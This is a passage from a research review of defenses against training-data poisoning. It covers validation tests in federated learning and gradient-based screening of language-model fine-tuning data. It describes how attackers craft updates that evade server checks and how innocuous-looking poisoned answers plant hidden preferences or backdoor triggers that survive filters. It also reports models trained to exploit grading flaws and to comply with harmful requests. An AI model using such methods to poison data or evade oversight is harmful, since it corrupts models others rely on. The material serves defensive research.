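A fully poisoned batch of 400 points is easy to detect, but an attacker who can add ten poisoned points to a large honest source is less likely to be caught than if the defender tested each point alone.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested their first attack while varying the number of points per device and the share of compromised devices. The table gives the final classifier's accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing.

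| Points per device | Devices compromised | No defense | Calibrated RONI | Test by device | Honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| 10 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 66% | 89% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 85% |
| 50 | 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 50 | 30% | 50% | 51% | 73% | 93% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 70 | 10% | 88% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 70 | 30% | 51% | 52% | 73% | 93% |
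| 70 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 72% | 93% |

When 30% or more of the devices were compromised, testing by device performed best by a wide margin. With 10% compromised and 50 points per device, it was worse than no defense at all. This is probably because its rejection threshold is zero, so any honest device whose data happen to lower accuracy slightly on the trusted set loses all 50 of its points.

Baracaldo and colleagues conclude that their method's advantage over RONI tends to shrink as devices contribute more points, but their figures support this only when 10% or 20% of the devices are compromised. In a separate run with 100 points per device, neither method helped once half of the devices were compromised. They attribute this to both of the compared models having learned from largely poisoned data.

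A calibrated threshold would reduce these false rejections. The defender could measure how much honest groups of the same size change the score and reject only groups that do much worse, as Nelson did with single emails. Calibration requires many more trusted points, since each calibration group is as large as a real one. Baracaldo and colleagues mention calibration as future work. They also suggest grouping by several features at once, such as device and software version, which would make the groups smaller.

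Time slices also have a minimum size, because each one must train a working detector. Cretu and colleagues found that three-hour slices gave the best results, while longer ones left fewer micro-models to vote. With three-hour slices on www1, the final detector raised false alarms on 99% of packets when it relied on one micro-model, 0.30% with 20 and 0.09% with all 100.

A defender can also screen users and their individual data points together. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* estimates effects by training on random subsets, and extends this method to nested data sources. The extended method estimates both which users have a large effect and which of their points cause it. The defender could then delete a few dozen posts and keep the rest of a user's contributions. This saves honest data only when the source as a whole, or some of its points, has a measurable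 effect.

Rejecting a whole source costs more when no other source has similar data, as with the Nottingham patient records in Ghorbani and Zou's study.

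## Applying the test to model updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the defender sees the sources of the training data but not the data itself. Google, for example, trains the word prediction in its Android keyboard this way. Its server sends the current model to users' phones, known as clients. Each client trains the model a little further on its own text and sends back a model update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server adds the average of the updates to the model and begins the next round. The text never leaves the phones, so the server can't look for odd examples or fix wrong labels.

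A malicious client can poison its own training data, or skip the training and send an arbitrary update. An attacker can also register many fake clients, called sybils. If the server takes a plain average, a single client can move the model anywhere by multiplying its update by a large number.

### Testing an update without retraining

The server can still hold a validation set of its own and test each update on it. If w is the current model and u is a client's update, the marginal impact is

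Δ(u) = A(w + u) − A(w)

Here A is the performance of a given model on the validation set. RONI has to train a new model to measure a candidate point's effect, but in federated learning the client has already done the training. The server only has to add the update to the current model and test the result on the validation set. Testing 15 client updates and the current model on 10,000 validation images takes 160,000 predictions per round and no training. The server must repeat the test every round because a client that behaved well in one round may attack in the next.

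### Honest clients that look harmful

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) reports a label-flipping attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and the malicious clients held 1s labelled as 7s. Without a defense, one malicious client caused the final model to misclassify 36% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96%. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

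They then added five malicious clients and, for 3,000 rounds, scored every update on 10,000 validation images spread evenly over the digits. A negative score meant rejection. In every round, all the clients scored below zero except the honest client that held the 1s. The server would have rejected nine of the ten honest clients along with the five attackers, and continued training on 1s alone.

A client that holds only 3s teaches the model to answer "3" more often, which makes it worse on the 90% of validation images that show other digits. The client with the 1s probably escaped rejection because the attackers had made the model bad at 1s, so its update helped more than it hurt.

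The test can reject updates that would have been useful together. Suppose a model has two parameters, both now at 0, and their best values are 1 and 0. One honest client's update would move them to (1, 3) and another's to (1, −3). If the loss is the squared distance from the best values, it is 1 at the start and 9 after either update alone, so the server rejects both. The average of the two updates moves the model to (1, 0), where the loss is zero. This is the reverse of the nearest-neighbor vote, where the planted emails were harmful only together.

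One digit per client is an extreme case, and most real clients' data overlap more. Fung and colleagues also used a threshold of zero, with no calibration like Nelson's. But a threshold calibrated on these honest clients would have to tolerate the harm that a one-digit client does, and the attackers' updates do similar harm.

Fung and colleagues instead propose FoolsGold, which uses no validation set. It gives less weight to clients whose updates keep resembling one another, assuming that sybils share a goal while honest clients differ. A lone attacker has no fellow sybils to resemble, and when there was only one backdoor client, FoolsGold mistakenly penalized many honest clients.

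### Leaving each client out

Another way to measure a client's effect is to leave it out of the average. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) adapts RONI in this way and adds it to three existing rules for combining clients' models. Krum picks the one client model closest to its neighbors. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter. All three limit what an outlier can do, but Fang and colleagues found attacks that beat them. In each round, malicious clients send models that push the combined model in the opposite direction from normal training.

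Their first defense, error-rate-based rejection, works as follows in each round:

1. The server combines all the clients' models by its usual rule and measures the error rate on a validation set.
2. For each client, it combines the models again without that client's and measures the error rate again.
3. The client's impact is the error rate with it minus the error rate without it.
4. The server drops the c clients with the largest impact and combines the rest. The number c is an upper limit on the malicious clients, which the server is assumed to know.

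Loss-based rejection follows the same procedure but uses the loss instead of the error rate. The combined version drops every client that either method would drop, which is between c and 2c clients.

Neither method has a rejection threshold. With c at 20, the server drops at least 20 clients in every round, even if all of them are honest. The right c is also hard to know when the server samples clients. If it draws ten per round from a large pool that is 20% malicious and always drops two, it will face three or more attackers in about a third of the rounds.

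The table gives error rates on handwritten digits for a simple linear classifier. Twenty of 100 clients were malicious and knew only their own data, and the validation set had 100 images.

| Combining rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no defense | Error-based | Loss-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 14% | 13% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
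| Trimmed mean | Krum | 12% | 15% | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | Krum | 13% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |

Loss-based rejection completely undid the trimmed-mean attack on two of the rules, while error-based rejection hardly helped on one and made things worse on the other. The small validation set probably explains much of the difference. The loss responds to much smaller changes than the error rate does, and with only 100 images, leaving out one client in 100 will seldom change a single prediction. Most clients then tie at zero impact on the error rate, and the server picks 20 of them more or less arbitrarily.

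None of the defenses stopped the attack on Krum. Krum uses only one client's model, so leaving out any of the others usually changes nothing. If the server leaves out the one Krum chose, Krum tends to choose a near copy, because the malicious clients send models that lie very close together. Each attacker's impact is then about zero, as it was for the third planted email. Testing each update alone would avoid this weakness but has the one that Fung and colleagues found.

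The Krum attack did only slight damage to trimmed mean and the median, and in those cases all three defenses increased the error. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the removal of honest clients. Without an attack, dropping at least 20 honest clients per round did not change the error rate, so losing honest data seems to matter mainly when some of the remaining clients are attackers. None of the attacks took the validation test into account, and an attacker who did so could presumably do better.

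Monitoring training error would not have helped either. It kept falling until the model converged, with no sudden rise that might have prompted the server to revert to an earlier version.

### Ranking updates by loss

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, tested each update alone but ranked the results. For a proposed step u, a learning rate γ and a small constant ρ, the score is

score(u) = L(w) − L(w − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

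The server scores each client's update by how much it lowers the loss on a few examples the server holds, minus a penalty for large updates, which do more harm if they are wrong. The server drops the b lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. It draws new examples in each round after the updates have arrived, so a client cannot fit its update to them.

Four examples were enough in most of the experiments. With 20 clients, the server made 84 predictions per round, less computation than one client did on its batch of 100 images. On CIFAR-10, with 12 of 20 clients sending reversed updates, training collapsed under every rule tested except Zeno. Krum, trimmed mean and the median need an honest majority, but Zeno needs only one honest client, provided b is at least the number of faulty clients.

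The faulty clients in these tests had flipped labels or reversed signs and did not try to evade the score. Zeno also made reasonable progress when clients held different data, but the server in that test still had the whole dataset. This condition fits a project that hands out its own data to volunteers' computers, but not a keyboard company that has never seen its users' messages.

### Comparing directions

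Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small clean "root" dataset and had it train on this set in each round, as if it were a client. The server then compares the direction of each client's update u with that of its own update u₀:

trust = max(0, cosine of the angle between u and u₀)

FLTrust rescales every client update to the length of the server's own update, u₀, so no client gains influence by sending a longer one. It then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust, and gives no weight to any that point away from u₀.

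FLTrust is close to a validation test, although it never measures performance. If the server and the client each take one small training step, the trust score is TracIn's dot product of two gradients, divided by the gradients' lengths.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious and 100 root examples. In one of the attacks, the attacker knew everything about the system and optimized the attack against FLTrust. Under attacks meant to raise the error rate, FLTrust's error rate stayed within four percentage points of what plain averaging achieved without an attack. Backdoor triggers worked at most 3% of the time. FLTrust still needed the clients' contributions. On handwritten digits, a model trained on the root data alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

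The results depend on the makeup of the root data. In another experiment, the researchers drew a growing share of the 100 root examples from a single class. Each table cell gives the error rate without an attack, then under the optimized attack. Random guessing gives a 90% error rate.

| Share of root data from one class | Handwritten digits | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 5%, 6% | 11%, 14% | 18%, 20% |
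| 40% | 6%, 8% | 12%, 16% | 18%, 27% |
| 60% | 8%, 13% | 15%, 90% | 21%, 68% |
| 80% | 11%, 90% | 16%, 90% | 90%, 90% |

FLTrust tolerated moderate skew in the root set well. At 60% skew on the clothing images, however, the model worked almost normally without an attack but did no better than guessing under one, so a server with a skewed root set might have no warning that its defense had stopped working.

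### Later attacks on FLTrust

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack for compromised devices that cannot communicate with one another and do not know the server's defense. Each device computes an honest update, then shifts it in a harmful direction by about as much as the global model normally changes between rounds. With 20% of clients compromised, the attack defeated eight defenses, and only FLTrust withstood it throughout. Over eight combinations of data, model and number of clients, FLTrust lost between 1.8 and 8.8 points of accuracy, while FLAME, which clusters the updates, limits their size and adds noise, lost between 44 and 79.

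Even without an attack, FLTrust's model was about six points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than one trained by plain averaging. XFED also does not test an attacker who targets FLTrust specifically. *Poisoning with A Pill*, from 2024, reports that its adapted malicious updates could match the server's direction as closely as honest ones do, and so get past FLTrust.

### Backdoors in federated fine-tuning

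Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested FLTrust in the now common setting where a company trains a model centrally and uses federated learning only to adapt it. Ten clients adapted the last layer of a sketch classifier for 50 rounds. Malicious clients added a pixel trigger to about a fifth of their drawings and labelled these "donut". The server's root set was 1,000 images left over from central training.

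| Malicious clients | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust | Accuracy on ordinary images, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 22% | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 31% | 4.0% | 97.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 55% | 50% | 96.8% |

A validation test on accuracy would have to rely on the last column, which hardly changed, as with other backdoors. Half the clients together moved the final accuracy by only half a point.

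FLTrust did much better, although it never excluded any client. Every client had a positive trust score in every round, because about 80% of each malicious client's drawings were ordinary and its update mostly agreed with the server's. With five malicious clients, the average trust score was 0.43 for honest clients and 0.16 for malicious ones, which cut the attackers' share of the total weight from 50% to 27%. Their updates, including the backdoor, still went into the model at this reduced weight. In that run the backdoor's success rate rose from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds, and Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that FLTrust slows the backdoor instead of eliminating it. These attackers did not adapt to the defense. They could have mixed in more ordinary data, which should raise their trust scores but weaken the backdoor in each round.

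When clients hold different data, the number of malicious clients doesn't reliably predict how much damage they do. In the same study, attackers relabelled circles as donuts. Three malicious clients happened to hold 64% of all the circles, and under plain averaging they made the model misclassify 12.6% of circles. Another group of five malicious clients held 21% of the circles and had no effect. FLTrust reduced the error caused by the group of three to 0.8%.

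### Attackers who can simulate the defense

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed a worst-case backdoor attacker who knows the server's rule and sees every honest update before sending its own. Against seven defenses on CIFAR-10, this attacker usually needed to control only one or two of 20 clients, and never more than four. A single malicious client was enough to defeat Krum, with the backdoor working 97% of the time.

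They did not test error-based rejection, loss-based rejection or FLTrust. They designed, but have not yet run, an attack on a defense that scores each client's model using clean data on the server. The attacker simulates the score, using its own clean data in place of the server's, then searches between an honest update and the fully malicious one for the most harmful update that still passes. StingRay showed that an attacker can simulate a validation test in the same way. The simulation's accuracy depends on how closely the attacker's data resemble the server's.

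In the same study, clean data were more useful for repairing the model than for judging the clients. In each round, the server trained the combined model a little further on 2,000 clean images. This failed against one malicious client when used alone, but three combinations that added a defense to remove or limit outlying updates withstood every attack that Fenaux and colleagues tried. The reasoning is that large malicious changes stand out, and a little clean training can erase small ones.

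### Where the server's examples come from

Some researchers object to any defense that needs data on the server. Mouri and colleagues argue that it breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server stores no client data. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, warns that it may violate the privacy guarantee. The objection is strongest when the examples come from clients, but they can come from other sources. According to Cao and colleagues, Google collected examples by having its employees type on the keyboard. They also suggest paying people to label examples. Perifanis and Pavlidis used data left over from an earlier stage, and *FedVG* (2026), which weights clients' updates by how the resulting models perform on a validation set, uses a public dataset.

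Data from these sources are clean enough if somebody checks them, but they may not resemble the clients' data. Employees of a technology company probably write about different things, in fewer languages, than a billion keyboard users do. The server cannot directly measure the difference, because it cannot look at the clients' data. More data would help, but Fenaux and colleagues limit the server to between 1% and 4% of the total, because a server with much more could train the model by itself.

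*FoggyTrust* (2026) points out that FLTrust may give honest clients low trust scores merely because their data differ from the server's root set, and *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) makes the same point about scores based on validation error. A hospital that treats a rare disease could lose its influence on a shared model this way, although its records may be the most useful ones for improving it. *FedVal* (2023) compares clients' losses separately on different parts of the validation data, which could reveal a client that does very well on one part and poorly on the rest, but it can't measure a client's skill on inputs that the validation data lack.

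All these tests also conflict with privacy, because they require the server to see each client's update, and updates leak information. From one update based on five drawings, Perifanis and Pavlidis could work out every class that the client had drawn. Given only the combined update of five or ten clients, they estimated the number of drawings in each class less accurately than an uninformed guess would. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, gives clients this protection but leaves the server with no individual update to test. The server could instead test sums over small groups, with the same drawbacks as other group tests.

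## Screening language-model fine-tuning data by its effect on behavior

A developer who fine-tunes a language model can read every training example, unlike the server in federated learning. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts with good answers. It can make the model comply with dangerous requests it used to refuse, even when none of the examples looks dangerous. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports that fine-tuning datasets often contain examples that weaken safety but are hard to identify from their surface content.

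*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He, Xia and Henderson picked 100 ordinary examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and fine-tuned a model on them. Attacks on the model then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The chosen examples contained no harmful content, and a disproportionate number were lists, bullet points or math questions.

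### A validation set of unwanted answers

A screen based on average performance would probably miss damage to a behavior that is rare in the validation set, such as refusal. Suppose one validation answer in 1,000 is a refusal, and every answer starts with a loss of 1. If fine-tuning doubles the loss on the refusal and lowers it by 1% on every other answer, the average falls from 1 to 0.991. The screen would count this as an improvement, although the model has become less likely to refuse.

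The defender can instead fill the validation set with answers the model should not give. Let L(S) be the average loss on these unwanted answers for a model trained on the set S. A low loss means that the model gives the answers a high probability, so the defender rejects a candidate point z that makes the loss fall too far:

Δ(z) = L(B ∪ {z}) − L(B), and the defender rejects z if Δ(z) < −τ

To avoid retraining, defenders use the same estimate as TracIn, the dot product g_U · g_z. Here g_U is the gradient of the loss on the unwanted answers, and g_z is the gradient of the loss on the candidate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the candidate also makes the unwanted answers more likely.

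Many methods divide the dot product of two gradients by the product of their lengths, which gives a similarity between −1 and 1. Suppose a model has two parameters and the unwanted answers have the gradient (3, 4). A candidate with the gradient (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and the defender would remove it. A candidate with the gradient (4, −3) scores 0, so a small training step on it would leave the unwanted answers about as likely as before.

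An unwanted answer also has ordinary features, such as being in English or giving advice, and harmless examples share them. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* treats this mixture as a key limitation of existing methods. He and colleagues dealt with it by collecting a safe and an unsafe answer to each prompt and subtracting one similarity from the other:

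score(z) = g_z · g_harm − g_z · g_safe

The shared features then largely cancel. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) instead traces unwanted outputs back to training data through the model's internal representations, on the grounds that parameter gradients are too noisy and take too much computation. It tests this method on harmful content and backdoor poisoning.

### Filtering almost a million examples

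Reddy and colleagues applied a gradient screen to all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset. Nobody had poisoned the dataset, and the researchers wanted to find ordinary data that weakens safety.

1. They took 43,469 prompts with unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, as the unwanted answers.
2. They computed a compressed gradient for each of these and for every Tulu 3 example, using a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B.
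3. They grouped the unsafe answers into clusters and scored each Tulu 3 example against the cluster centers.
4. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and fine-tuned other models on the rest.

The compression comes from LoRIF, without its Hessian approximation. Reddy and colleagues also computed gradients for only the model's last four blocks of layers, which cut the time by about 92%. Processing all of Tulu 3 took an hour on eight GPUs.

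The researchers tested the fine-tuned models with an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs. For the middle column, another language model rated the safety of every example's content, and the researchers removed the 20% rated least safe.

| Fine-tuned model | All of Tulu 3 | After the content judge | After the gradient screen |
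|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative. The success rate fell by 7 to 11 percentage points, and more than a quarter of the attacks still worked. The gradient screen also did best against a second attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation. Tulu 3 is fairly clean, so the content judge may have had little to find, but it still had to remove a fifth of the data.

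The gradient screen discarded about 188,000 examples. Nobody knows how many of them were harmful, so there is no false-rejection rate to compare with RONI's 3%. Discarding them had little effect on the models' scores on math, coding and medical questions, which mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. A screen that measured only general ability would therefore have found little wrong with these examples.

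Among math problems with worked solutions, the screen more often removed those in which Python code had crashed. It also tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct examples like these may reinforce immediate compliance, but stress that they have not established a cause. A contributor of simple coding exercises would lose more data than a contributor of differential equations, despite having done nothing wrong.

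Results on known harmful data give a better idea of how accurate the scores are. Models fine-tuned on code with security holes can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which is called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues collected such answers from two misaligned models and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples against them. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. Both models had already trained on the insecure code, so the test is more like an investigation after an attack than a screen before training.

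*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, also retrained models after removing the 30 examples that each method flagged as most unsafe. In the setting it tested, removing examples by gradient similarity improved safety more than removing those flagged by WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether prompts and answers are harmful.

### Ranking examples of bad advice

When most of the data is harmful, the defender has to tell which examples do the most damage. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. In one example, the advice to an aspiring digital marketer is to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out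 burning oil.

To build the behavioral validation set, the researchers collected ten answers from the misaligned model to each of 44 questions, and a second model rated each answer from 0 to 9. Each answer's weight in the gradient was its rating minus the average rating for that question. Good and bad answers to the same question therefore had weights of opposite sign, which removes much of what they have in common. The researchers estimated influence both by plain gradient similarity and with an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC, which did slightly better.

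They then tried several filters, each of which removed a fifth of the advice. For each filter, they trained 12 models, one for each combination of four random starting points and three orders of the examples.

| Which 20% the researchers removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
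| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the same number of examples lowered the rate by five points or raised it by almost ten, depending on which ones were removed, so the influence scores are informative. WildGuard correctly labelled all the advice as harmful, so the researchers had to rank the examples by its confidence. WildGuard was not built for such ranking, and they think a better harmfulness classifier may exist.

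A mixture of half good and half bad advice gave WildGuard a fairer test. WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. But when each method was used to remove a fifth of the data, the models trained on the data filtered by EK-FAC were slightly less misaligned. EK-FAC removed a little good advice, but the bad advice it removed was more harmful than what WildGuard removed. The results were close enough that a defender facing an obvious mixture of good and bad data could reasonably use WildGuard, which is much simpler.

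The influence filter did little to reduce misalignment in the career model because four fifths of the bad advice remained. The low-influence examples were also harmful. Training on 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced misalignment rates of up to 60% when the researchers chose the most harmful examples and 20% when they chose the least harmful. A defender would do much better to reject the whole file than to remove only its worst fifth.

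Influence scores also depend on the model. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the calculation with different random seeds of one model, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model still helped, but usually less than a model's own. Reddy and colleagues' gains from a single small Qwen model are therefore likely to be smaller than those a developer could get by scoring the data with the model that will be trained on it.

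### Naming the harm in advance

A defender can use these filters only with examples of the unwanted behavior. Reddy and colleagues used one collection of unsafe answers and did not test other target sets or specific behaviors such as flattery. Answers that contain dangerous instructions would be a poor guide to training data that makes a model praise a particular company. A spam filter has the same problem when its validation set lacks the rival's bid, though a set of unwanted answers can cover more cases than one email. Paulo and colleagues found that scores built from one type of question, such as personal advice, predicted misalignment on the other types only slightly less well.

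Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a method meant to find both an unwanted behavior and its cause. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Goodfire's researchers used probes to look for changes that appeared during the preference training of OLMo 2 7B, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In one such change, the model began to comply with certain harmful requests it used to refuse. Removing the examples that the probes flagged and retraining significantly reduced this compliance. A defender still has to examine the model on prompts where the change appears, which is hard to do for a backdoor with a secret trigger.

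### Poison that survives reading

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a preference for a chosen person, country or religion in fine-tuning data. They instructed a "teacher" language model to favor the target and to write short answers to general prompts. Then they removed every answer that matched any of about 100 text patterns or in which a second model detected the preference. The remaining answers look innocent. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher for a pro-British dataset answered "A software intermediary."

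Models fine-tuned on these answers still picked up the preference, including models made by companies other than the teacher's. The researchers measured this by asking each model 50 variants of a question about its favorite in some category. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each of 11 defenses. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defense | What it uses | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan |
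|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | Nothing | 66% | 78% |
| Word counts | Text, compared with a standard dataset | 72% | 84% |
| Word counts, informed | Text, compared with a clean copy of the dataset | 68% | 84% |
| Model as judge | Text | 74% | 62% |
| Model as judge, informed | Text and a description of the attack | 46% | 68% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer | Rewrites the text | 32% | 24% |
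| Activation clustering | Numerical summary of the text | 56% | 64% |
| Spectral signatures | Numerical summary of the text | 72% | 78% |
| SPECTRE | Numerical summary of the text | 56% | 82% |
| Isolation forest | Numerical summary of the text | 50% | 68% |
| Poison classifier | Text, after training on labelled poison | 34% | 56% |

None of the 11 defenses measures what an example does to the model that trains on it. Here, activation clustering and the next three methods worked on summaries from a separate, general-purpose sentence model, and the poison classifier is a model trained to recognize poisoned text. Each figure in the table comes from 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, and few defenses other than paraphrasing and the classifier clearly beat random removal. The informed judge, which knew exactly how the attack worked, caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples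 for any of the four targets in the main experiments.

Draganov and colleagues did not test an influence filter, so these results don't show whether one would work. A defender using one would have to guess the target to build the validation set. Every example in the main datasets was also poisoned, so removing the worst fifth would leave the rest, as it did with the career advice.

A batch test is more promising. The researchers asked the trained models direct questions, such as what their favorite thing was, and had a judge model look for signs that something was off. The judge found such signs in every evaluation of the models with the pro-Reagan preference, compared with 30% for the clean model. In effect, this test compares models trained with and without the suspect data on a behavioral validation set. It did much worse on backdoored models, which favored Catholicism when the prompt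 hinted at Reagan. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

Content-based screens can also fail against an attacker who practices against them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data that passed a safety screen still made a small model misaligned.

### Testing before the mixture is final

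Developers usually combine fine-tuning data from several sources, so a natural screen would be to test each source before adding it. Phantom Transfer gives some support for this. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so the effect would be strongest in a model trained on a poisoned file alone, and mixing in clean data would weaken it.

The counterexample is Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor, which appeared only after they added clean lists of numbers to the poisoned ones. In a further test, they kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The model answered 58.7% of the trigger prompts in German when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but answered none in German when all of them were. A developer who tested the poisoned file as a separate batch would have accepted it.

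Two other experiments show the same effect in visible behavior. In one, the poison was 600 requests from "Michael" for the name of a bird, answered with historical names no longer in use. Fine-tuned on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's other questions in a 19th-century manner at most 10% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, it did so 71.9% of the time.

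The other experiment is closer to practice. Some developers train models on examples of cheating, such as exploiting a flawed grading rule, under a system prompt that explicitly asks for it, hoping that the model will connect the cheating with the prompt and behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 such examples. Under the cheating prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, only slightly more than the 4.3% for the model before this training. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt peaked at 15.7% during training. Under the normal prompt it was 4.5%.

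A developer could therefore miss the harm by testing the cheating examples without the ordinary ones, or by testing the final model without the cheating prompt. The first mistake is like testing the planted emails in the nearest-neighbor vote one at a time. A behavioral validation set should include prompts worded like those in the training data to avoid the second.

Scoring single examples does not solve the problem either. The method of Reddy and colleagues scores each example using a fixed reference model and a fixed set of unwanted answers, so the score stays the same whether the rest of the training data is clean, poisoned or missing, even though the example's effect changes.

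RONI's small base sets would work against the defender here. A small base set magnifies the effect of a dictionary email, but the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples to appear, regardless of the amount of clean data. A defender who trained on a random 5% of the 105,000 lists to save time would include only about 250 poisoned ones. The regression formula of Clarke and colleagues, with their illustrative constants, predicts that the model would pick up 14% of the behavior, compared with 76% from the full set. In their experiments, a poisoned share that produced a strong backdoor in a large training set could produce none in a small one.

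The training method also matters. A Gemma model trained on the number lists with plain gradient descent, instead of the more common AdamW optimizer, never answered in German. A trial run is therefore informative only if it uses nearly the full mixture and the same training procedure as the final run, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the mixture changes. Repeating it is practical for a fine-tuning run of a few hours but not for pretraining.

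The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, but replacing half of them only weakened the backdoor. Adding unrelated data therefore doesn't reliably remove the backdoor, because closely matched clean data already in the mixture can still provide the contrast.

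Removing the trigger worked better. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from every prompt, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that developers standardize templates and tags that identify each example's source before mixing data, though they have not tested this. Standardizing them would not help if the trigger were the subject of the prompts. This could happen when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialists, such as one for medicine and one for code. If the medical model had an unwanted trait, the new model might show it only in answers about medicine.
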